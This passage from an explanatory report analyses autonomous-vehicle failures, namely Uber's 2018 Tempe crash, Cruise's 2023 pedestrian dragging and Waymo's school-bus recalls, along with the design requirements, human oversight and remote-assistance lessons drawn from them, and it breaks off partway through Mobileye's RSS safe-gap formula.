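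Removing the pause while keeping the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 mph. The braking limits were also well below what the car could do. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 20 metres, just short of the pedestrian, but a delay of a seventh of a second would have been enough for it to reach her.

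The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming perfect sensors. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In a track test by Thatcham Research in the UK, the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably before hitting it.

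Many accounts treat the car's two braking systems, Volvo's and Uber's, as one. According to Automotive Fleet, the NTSB's preliminary report said that Uber did not enable automatic braking under computer control, to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, still says that emergency braking "was disabled". Volvo's system was disabled, but Uber's own could brake at up to 0.71 g if that would prevent a collision.

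### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because she was distracted throughout the trip by her personal phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data show no interaction at the time, and streaming records show that her account was playing a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time.

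The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and failing to take adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in less than a year. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

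Other contributing factors were the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as Insurance Journal reported in *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

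The NTSB does not decide legal liability. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil case out of court (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, let the car brake hard to soften an unavoidable crash, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. In the idealised calculation, a car that starts braking at 1.2 seconds under the new limit is travelling at about 22 mph on impact.

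Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the person at the wheel looks away for several seconds.

Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. According to the company, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began braking more than 4 seconds before it, which prevented the collision in the simulation. This was the company's own test on a case its engineers already knew. Because the new software also classified her correctly, the simulation doesn't show how well it would have coped if its classification had kept changing.

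False alarms also do not appear to have made the pause necessary, at least at low speed. After removing it, Uber reported no increase in hard braking for false emergencies, but its cars were by then travelling at no more than 25 mph.

### Missing requirements and trade-offs

When the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's tracking history, because nothing required it to keep following the object. It also had no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. This second omission is surprising because Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told the NTSB that they met them routinely. Arizona law also required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians on any roadway.

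The car's perception system wrongly classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. The NTSB considers such errors normal in a system under development, so a safe design has to tolerate them. To avoid her, the car needed to predict her path, which it could have done from her successive positions without classifying her.

*Machine Learning with Requirements* (2023) cites the crash to argue that engineers should build explicit requirements into the learning components, such as a rule that a traffic light can't be red and green at once. A similar rule could stop the system from reclassifying an object from vehicle to bicycle, but it might lock in a wrong first guess. Keeping the object's tracking history avoids that problem.

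The pause and the decision to switch off Volvo's system were deliberate trade-offs. A car with imperfect perception has to risk either failing to brake for a person or braking for an obstacle that isn't there. Uber accepted more risk of braking too late and relied on the operator to compensate. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but objected that Uber had also removed other safeguards. Ladkin also saw good reasons to switch off one of two safety systems, since analysing every interaction between them can be an enormous task, though he thought changing the radar frequency would have been better.

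The rule against braking to soften a crash is harder to classify. Uber chose it deliberately, but the NTSB reports no separate reason for it, and false alarms should have been less of a concern after the software had spent a second checking the hazard. The rule treated a collision at 15 mph as no better than one at 39 mph, although the car has only about a seventh as much kinetic energy at the lower speed. The design lacked a requirement to make an unavoidable crash as mild as possible.

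The software did what its design required, but the operator broke a rule against using her phone. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports her claim that Uber had told her to monitor a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, continuously. Uber says she was supposed to do so only when she wasn't driving. If her account is right, her instructions conflicted, though that would not explain the television show. Even if Uber's account is right, a lone operator sometimes had to look away from the road to record events on the tablet. A second person had done this job until a few months before the crash.

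## The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian along 5th Street in San Francisco. The car was carrying no passengers and belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM) that ran a robotaxi service in the city. A human driver in a Nissan hit the pedestrian first and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her some 20 feet (6 metres).

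Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) merged their timelines and drew the safety lessons that both firms had left out of scope. The evidence comes almost entirely from Cruise. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says Exponent is known for working with defendants and complains that the redactions hide even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, so any admissions in them deserve more weight than the excuses.

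### Before the impact

The two cars had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the kerb lane. After the light turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
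|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.55 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
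| 1.83 to 8.8 | Up to 7.7 | It pulls forward, dragging her |

The software had tracked her correctly for more than half a minute. It correctly predicted that she would be out of the car's lane by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for her and for the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked those paths only against the car's own route, not for collisions between other road users.

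The robotaxi lost track of the pedestrian two seconds before the impact and recognised her only intermittently after that. It braked because something was in the road ahead.

### The minimal risk condition

When an automated car can't carry on normally, it is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state. Koopman points out that the name is too strong. Under the standard that defines the term, the stop must reduce the risk of a crash but need not be the least risky option available. California's regulations describe it as a low-risk condition that the vehicle enters when its driving system fails or a human driver doesn't take over on request.

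Stopping in place is often a poor choice because a car standing in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, forces other drivers to swerve around it, and can block an ambulance. Cruise's cars had already become stranded in San Francisco traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects that criticism of those incidents encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly.

A Cruise car's response to a fault depended on how serious it was. With a minor fault, the car could finish its trip or its shift. With a more serious one, it pulled over, and if it lost its main driving functions, it stopped quickly in its lane. After a collision, the software estimated how badly someone might be hurt from the type of object and the part of the car it had struck, then chose between an emergency stop and a stop in the outermost lane. Most drivers would stop in the outermost lane after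 a scrape with another car. An anonymous former industry executive told Dan Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, that companies treat such manoeuvres as "magic pixie dust making AVs safe".

### Why the car moved again

To work out where it had been hit, the robotaxi used the tracked object's position just before the impact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the car's body blocked most of her from the lidar. Only one leg was visible, bent up and out towards the next lane. The software used this limited tracking data to place her beside the car, and classed the crash as a side impact. A side impact called for a stop in the outermost lane, a milder response than the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

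The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should have stayed where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor. Correcting either error would apparently have kept the car still.

A rule that a person must approve any movement after a crash would also have kept the car still until an operator connected. Cruise had contractors in Arizona who monitored its cars and could see and hear through them, and they connected to this one within five seconds of the impact. Fortune (2024) reported that by the time a three-second video of the crash reached their screens, the car had begun to pull over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The car had stopped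 for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. If it had waited three or four seconds more, an operator would have been connected before it moved.

In a second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, Koopman (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely, as could a safety driver in the car. A safety driver may not be watching, however, as happened in Tempe, and remote staff can be slow to answer, a problem that Waymo's robotaxis later ran into. A human check can also fail. Cruise's incident team at first rated this crash as minor and did not change the rating until 11:31 p.m., two hours after the crash.

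### Why it stopped

The robotaxi stopped after 20 feet because one of its wheels was turning at the wrong speed. About 3.8 seconds after the impact, the pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion enough to trigger its traction control. The left rear wheel's rotation count then diverged from the others, and at 5.8 seconds the car entered a degraded state, one of the modes Cruise had designed for malfunctions. According to the timeline in Luu's notes, the software had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. The car came to rest three seconds later.

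The car's side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. Without the wheel slip, the car might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop. The stop is therefore weak evidence of how the car would have responded to another person trapped underneath it, whose body might not have touched a wheel.

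### Could it have braked earlier?

On the day after the crash, Cruise staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licensed their driverless cars. In messages afterwards, which Luu transcribes, two of them agreed that the officials had asked an "insane hypothetical" about whether a car should predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake for it. One of them called this unrealistic, and added that she was more concerned that no regulator had really noticed the car moving after it rolled over the pedestrian.

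Cruise maintained that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the car could have avoided any contact by braking as late as 0.78 seconds before the impact. The Nissan had hit her more than two seconds before that point, so the car would have had time to stop if the software had treated the collision in the next lane as a reason to brake.

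She landed in the robotaxi's lane at that same last moment, so a car that did not respond until then would have had to react instantly to avoid hitting her. The software took about half a second to react. Exponent notes that braking during that time might still have made the impact less severe.

Exponent concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, because people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. That seems right for most drivers, but one who saw the Nissan hit her and responded in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the impact, just inside Exponent's deadline. Koopman objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. It excuses the robotaxi's acceleration towards a person because the software could predict precisely when she would be out of its way, then excuses the late braking because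 a human could not have reacted so fast.

Koopman's own criticism of the car starts earlier, when it sped up by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the pedestrian was in its lane. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to reduce speed "or take any other action" needed to keep the person safe, and Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken it. The wording leaves Cruise some room to argue otherwise, since she did get clear of the lane. Regardless of the law, he argues, a car that speeds up because it is confident in a prediction has less time to react if something unexpected happens. This one had several warnings that something might: the pedestrian had stopped in a live traffic lane, another car was heading for her, and that car then hit her.

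Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case". According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that its old software would have had a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance is between about 5% and 40%. One crash isn't enough to show which rate is closer to the truth, but a company that plans to run large fleets in many cities should expect events this rare.

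### The rule, the trigger or perception

There is less disagreement about what the car did after the impact. Even Exponent wrote that an alert and attentive human driver "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation", although the Nissan's driver, who had also hit her, fled. The dispute is over which part of the design was at fault.

Exponent's root cause points to a perception error. The software had a suitable response for a frontal impact but failed to select it because it had located the pedestrian incorrectly. This is like the robot in the dinner-table example being told to keep the leftovers but mistaking the roast for scraps. The fix would be better sensing around the front of the car or a better way of working out where an impact occurred.

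But Exponent also reports that, when choosing a response to a collision, the software treated everything except motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a possible pedestrian. For that reason, Exponent does not count the software's failure to keep recognising the pedestrian among the causes of the dragging. The rule let the car drive on, even though the software was treating what it had hit as a possible pedestrian, because the software had placed the impact at the car's side. A person hit by the side of a car can fall under its rear wheels, so the rule would have been dangerous even if the car had correctly detected a side impact, and better perception alone would not have fixed it.

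The trigger made this worse by giving a definite answer when information was missing. The software had almost no view of the pedestrian at the moment of impact, yet it classified the impact as being on the side of the car. An attentive driver who feels a bump and can't see what caused it doesn't know where the person is either, so they get out to look. Koopman wants the same response built into the car. He argues that because it had recently tracked a pedestrian who was probably struck, and had then lost track of them, it should have needed at least an override from the remote staff before moving. More generally, he wants a car to stay still after a crash until the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath, is unambiguous.

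Cruise's design lacked that requirement, which would have prevented the dragging despite both the side-impact error and the map error. It would also cover other perception errors that nobody has thought of yet. The drawback is that some cars will stand in the road after harmless bumps, waiting for someone to look.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman takes this as a reason to look beyond component failures. In a component failure, a part stops doing what it was designed to do, such as a camera that goes dark or a program that crashes. In a functional insufficiency, every part works as designed, but the design is inadequate for the situation. The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards of this kind. The mislabelled map comes closest to an ordinary defect, but Koopman argues that map errors are inevitable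 and a safe car has to cope with them.

The distinction matters for testing because checking a part against its specification finds only component failures. Cruise's cars monitored themselves continuously for malfunctions. On 2 October, that monitoring stopped the car from dragging a trapped person any further only because the software mistook the person's effect on the car for a broken sensor.

### The recall and the end of the service

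Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 because they may try to pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary", according to its filing with NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator. By then, Cruise had installed an update on its supervised test cars, according to a company statement in Autonomous Vehicle International. The recall concerned only what a car does after a collision, so it did not address Koopman's complaints about the seconds before one.

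California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had not told the Department of Motor Vehicles about the dragging at their first meeting. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless cars across the country. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

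## Waymo robotaxis at school buses and dark traffic lights, 2025–2026

American drivers learn to stop for a school bus showing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off, because children may be crossing the road in front of the bus. The law is slightly more detailed. Blad (2026) explains in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that every state requires traffic in both directions to stop on a two-lane road without a median, but states differ on wider or divided roads.

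Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In late 2025 it recalled the software in more than 3,000 of them because some had slowed or stopped for a school bus, as the rule requires, but then driven on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

### Why stopped cars set off again

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out on the left and its crossing arm out at the front. A crossing arm is a bar that makes children walk far enough ahead of the bus for the driver to see them. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passing the crossing arm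 near children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA. Waymo's software has features to keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. If a car yielding to a school bus calculated that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, it drove on to clear the way.

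Those features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, cars waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that they were delaying it.

The requirements to wait for a stopped school bus and not to impede a priority vehicle usually didn't conflict on the street. A bus that is letting children off isn't about to move, so a car that waits for it satisfies both. But the software wrongly predicted that the bus, as a priority vehicle, needed to move and that the car was in its way. Under that prediction the car could satisfy only one requirement, and the design allowed it to follow the wrong one. The error exposed a missing requirement, a statement of which rule takes precedence when both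 seem to apply. Real conflicts can also happen, for instance if an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus.

Like the dinner host's rules about the bare table and the vase, Waymo's two requirements were compatible until something else changed, in this case another part of the software. Testing either requirement alone would not have revealed the conflict.

Waymo's update means the software no longer ranks moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. This fix is more reliable than better prediction alone because the ranking still holds when a prediction is wrong. Engineers who write traffic rules as formulas have to rank them for the same reason.

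### The fix and the violations that followed

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October 2025 while analysing a rise in how often the company's cars passed a school bus with its stop arm out. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

The Austin school district had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reported that in one of them, a Waymo car drove past a stopped school bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Atlanta's schools had counted six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens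 now?* (2025).

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo by e-mail whether it would do so, had a fix, or planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined the district's request. Austin's school police chief told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", according to Wilkins's *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* (2025).

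On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles. The recall was a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. No car had to go back to a workshop, since Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

The recall report contains signs that this fault was only one of several, in which case correcting it would leave the others in place. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the two school districts had reported 25 violations. Police don't cite every violation, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But Atlanta's count began in May, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo's engineers also found the fault by investigating an *increased* rate of passing buses, which implies that cars had sometimes passed buses before.

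Violations continued after 17 November. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had cited at least three by the time of the recall. By late January 2026, total violations had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, according to Blad. On 19 December, a car in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus.

NHTSA opened a recall query on 6 November 2026 to investigate whether the remedy had worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy.

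That majority shows that the cars kept breaking the rule after Waymo had reported the defect as remedied, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents. If NHTSA's count starts with the 2025 school year, about three months of term passed before Waymo completed the fix, and about nine between the fix and the query. At a constant rate, roughly three-quarters of the incidents would then fall after the fix, so a bare majority would be compatible with a falling rate.

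Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is also hard to interpret, because a citation requires somebody to record and report the violation and the police to act on it, and schools were closed for part of those eight months. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB has been investigating a case from 25 March 2026, so both dates fit a real improvement in the spring. Only a count of violations per encounter with a stopped bus could show whether the cars improved. NHTSA had asked Waymo in December 2025 how many such encounters each of its cars had had.

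A similar fault appeared at junctions where police officers direct traffic. Waymo filed another recall on 19 November 2026 after a collision in which one of its cars had followed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A human driver who loses sight of the officer behind a passing lorry knows that the order to stop still applies, but software must remember why it stopped in order to stay stopped. Uber's software in Tempe made a comparable mistake when it discarded an object's earlier positions.

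### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

When a Waymo car can't determine whether a school bus is loading children, it can request help from Waymo's remote assistance staff, who answer its questions but don't drive it. On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo to explain the staff's role at school buses, including when they may let a car proceed. This was the first question in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), and Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to answer.

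Eight days before that deadline, at about 7:55 a.m., an empty Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin approached an oncoming school bus in daylight and clear weather. The bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

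1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, and its account gives no reason for the agent's answer.

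The Waymo car had the right rule, had already obeyed it and had asked a person about the right fact. Under the classification used for the table-clearing robot, this was a misreading of the situation, though a person made the error. Requiring human approval would have kept the Cruise car stopped in San Francisco, but the Waymo car was already stopped and moved because of the person's answer.

Asking is useful even at a school bus, because a car that mistook a parked, empty bus for a loading one might otherwise wait behind it indefinitely. If the agent wrongly answers "Yes", the car waits longer than it needs to, but a wrong "No" is much more serious because it may send the car towards a child. Asking about the vegetable bed helped the gardening robot because its owner answered correctly. Asking helps less as answers become less reliable, including when a software agent asks its user a clarifying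 question.

Even a low error rate adds up across a fleet. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, but it has not said how often they query remote staff or how often the staff are wrong. If the cars asked about 1,000 buses with active signals and the staff answered 99% of the questions correctly, ten cars would get false permission to pass. A design could accept a "Yes" from one person but require a "No" to agree with the car's own cameras or with a second person before the car moves. Without such a rule, a hurried reply can override a correct decision to stop. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance.

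### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars had a suitable rule, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

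Sometimes, however, a car sent remote assistance a request to confirm its decision before crossing. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and the late answers added to the congestion. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes cars that appeared to stand still in junctions and traffic lanes, some of them blocking others. Waymo eventually paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups.

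A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. Suppose that staff can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive 20, but receive 40 during a power cut. The queue then grows by ten cars a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that sends a request then waits ten minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented, but a queue will grow whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Real delays may be worse, because waiting cars block streets and create unusual situations that cause other cars to send more requests.

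A company can plan its staffing for ordinary days because one car's uncertainty is mostly unrelated to another's. A power cut breaks that assumption by making every car in the area uncertain about the same thing at once. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages, but the fleet had since grown too large for them.

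Smith first commented before Waymo had explained the jams, and he labelled his explanations as speculation. He wrote that the power cut might have interrupted wireless communication, or that the cars might have rejected every suggestion from staff. He also suggested that the companies' systems for sorting and assigning requests might not cope when requests exceeded capacity. Waymo's account of a backlog fits that last explanation best, though it leaves out how the company handled the queue.

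Under the industry's classification, a "level 4" vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop without relying on anyone to take over. Smith says a car that simply halts in a live lane while it waits, in a way no human driver would, arguably belongs in level 3. He has been pressing the body that writes the standard to set minimum requirements for this safe stop, known as the "minimal risk condition", so that being stationary is not enough to qualify.

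A car that stands still until it hears from staff complies with the law in front of a loading school bus, but at a dark junction it obstructs everyone behind it, perhaps including a fire engine. A car that requests help therefore also needs a safe action to take while it waits, chosen for its location. Waymo's stated remedy was to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the staff's workload by removing some of their checks, which is reasonable where the rule is as clear as the one for dark junctions.

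### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles on 6 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop.

The car detected the hazard but responded wrongly, because its design did not require it to stop for water it might not be able to cross. Slowing down is too cautious if the water is shallow and not cautious enough if it is deep. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous because of the traffic behind, but Waymo's filing does not give this as the reason for not requiring a stop.

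Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain without changing that response. From the day of the incident, the company used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. In May it was still developing a final remedy. It took the same approach to closed freeway lanes in November 2026. After its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, California barred them from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Withdrawing the cars works immediately and doesn't require a full understanding of the fault, but it only helps if the company can predict where the hazard will be.

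### A better average and a broken rule

In December 2025, NPR reported Waymo's claim that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates. By November 2026, Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

Waymo produces these figures itself by comparing its cars' record with a benchmark for human drivers. NPR also mentions independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* that support the claim that the cars are safer. The difference is large enough that moderate errors in the benchmark would not remove it, but the comparison still has several limits.

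- The human benchmark has to match the roads and conditions in which the robotaxis drive. Waymo can withdraw its cars from flooded roads and freeways, while people go on using them.
- Human drivers don't report all their minor crashes, which makes the human record look better than it is.
- The average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car can beat that average and still do worse than an attentive driver in a particular situation.
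- Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025. American traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so that distance is too short for a useful comparison of deaths.
- The record combines many versions of the software. The school-bus fault arrived with a single release, and good results from earlier releases could not have ruled it out.

Waymo used a human baseline again after one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. This baseline is stricter than the average driver, but the model starts from the speed the car was already going. NHTSA is also asking how the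 cars should behave near schools at drop-off time, including whether a careful driver would have been going slower. Koopman raised the same objection to Exponent's analysis of the Cruise crash.

Waymo also claims to outperform people at school buses, and rough figures make that plausible. Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. They drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which gives one violation per 76,000 miles. Austin and Atlanta had recorded 32 Waymo violations by late January 2026. By then, Waymo's fleet had driven nearly 50 million miles since the start of the school year, at about 2 million a week, which gives one recorded violation per 1.5 million miles. If only a tenth of those miles were in the two cities, the figure would be about one per 150,000, still half the human rate. But the human estimate is meant to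 cover every violation, while the Waymo count includes only those the two districts recorded, and robotaxis drive many of their miles when no school buses are out. In the 12 January incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's.

Repeated violations hardly affect the crash statistics, because most of them end without a crash. Suppose Waymo's cars had nine serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100. If passing school buses caused one more, Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would fall only from 91% to 90%. A parent in Austin could reasonably find that one crash intolerable. The lack of collisions so far is also weak evidence that the violations are harmless. Thirty-two passes without a collision are statistically compatible with a risk as high as 9% per pass, although the true risk is surely far lower. Waymo points out that its cars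 could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

A low crash rate doesn't excuse a fleet from obeying the school-bus rule, just as a clean accident record doesn't legally excuse a human driver who ignores a stopped bus. Waymo's violations also differ in kind from those of human drivers. Millions of people pass school buses for separate reasons, whereas Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault in it will recur wherever the same conditions do. One update can correct the whole fleet, but until a correction works, the company knows that its cars may break the rule again.

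Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what should make a company take its cars off the road once it has documented proof that they are breaking a traffic law. He notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars during school-bus hours if it did not want to suspend the service. Waymo restricted its cars the same day one of them drove into a flood, but after 19 documented violations in Austin, it refused the city's request for a restriction limited to about eight hours of each school day.

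## Attempts to write down what good driving is

The rule about stopped school buses fits in one sentence, but much of good driving is harder to put into words. For example, a careful driver keeps a sensible distance from the car ahead and knows when to bend one rule to respect another. Engineers and lawmakers have tried to define good driving for driverless cars using a formula, a ranking of rules, and a comparison with a good human driver.

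### A formula for the safe gap

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) comes from Mobileye, a maker of driving technology that belonged to Intel. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turn it into five rules:

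- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

RSS is meant to keep a car from ever causing a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by traffic can't stop the others from driving into it.

The first rule becomes a minimum gap between two cars. Suppose the rear car is travelling at speed *v*ᵣ when the front car, travelling at *v*f, brakes at a rate of at most *b*f. During its response time *ρ*, the rear car may accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*ᵣ until it stops.

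1. During the response time, the rear car covers at most *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of at most *v*ᵣ + *aρ*.
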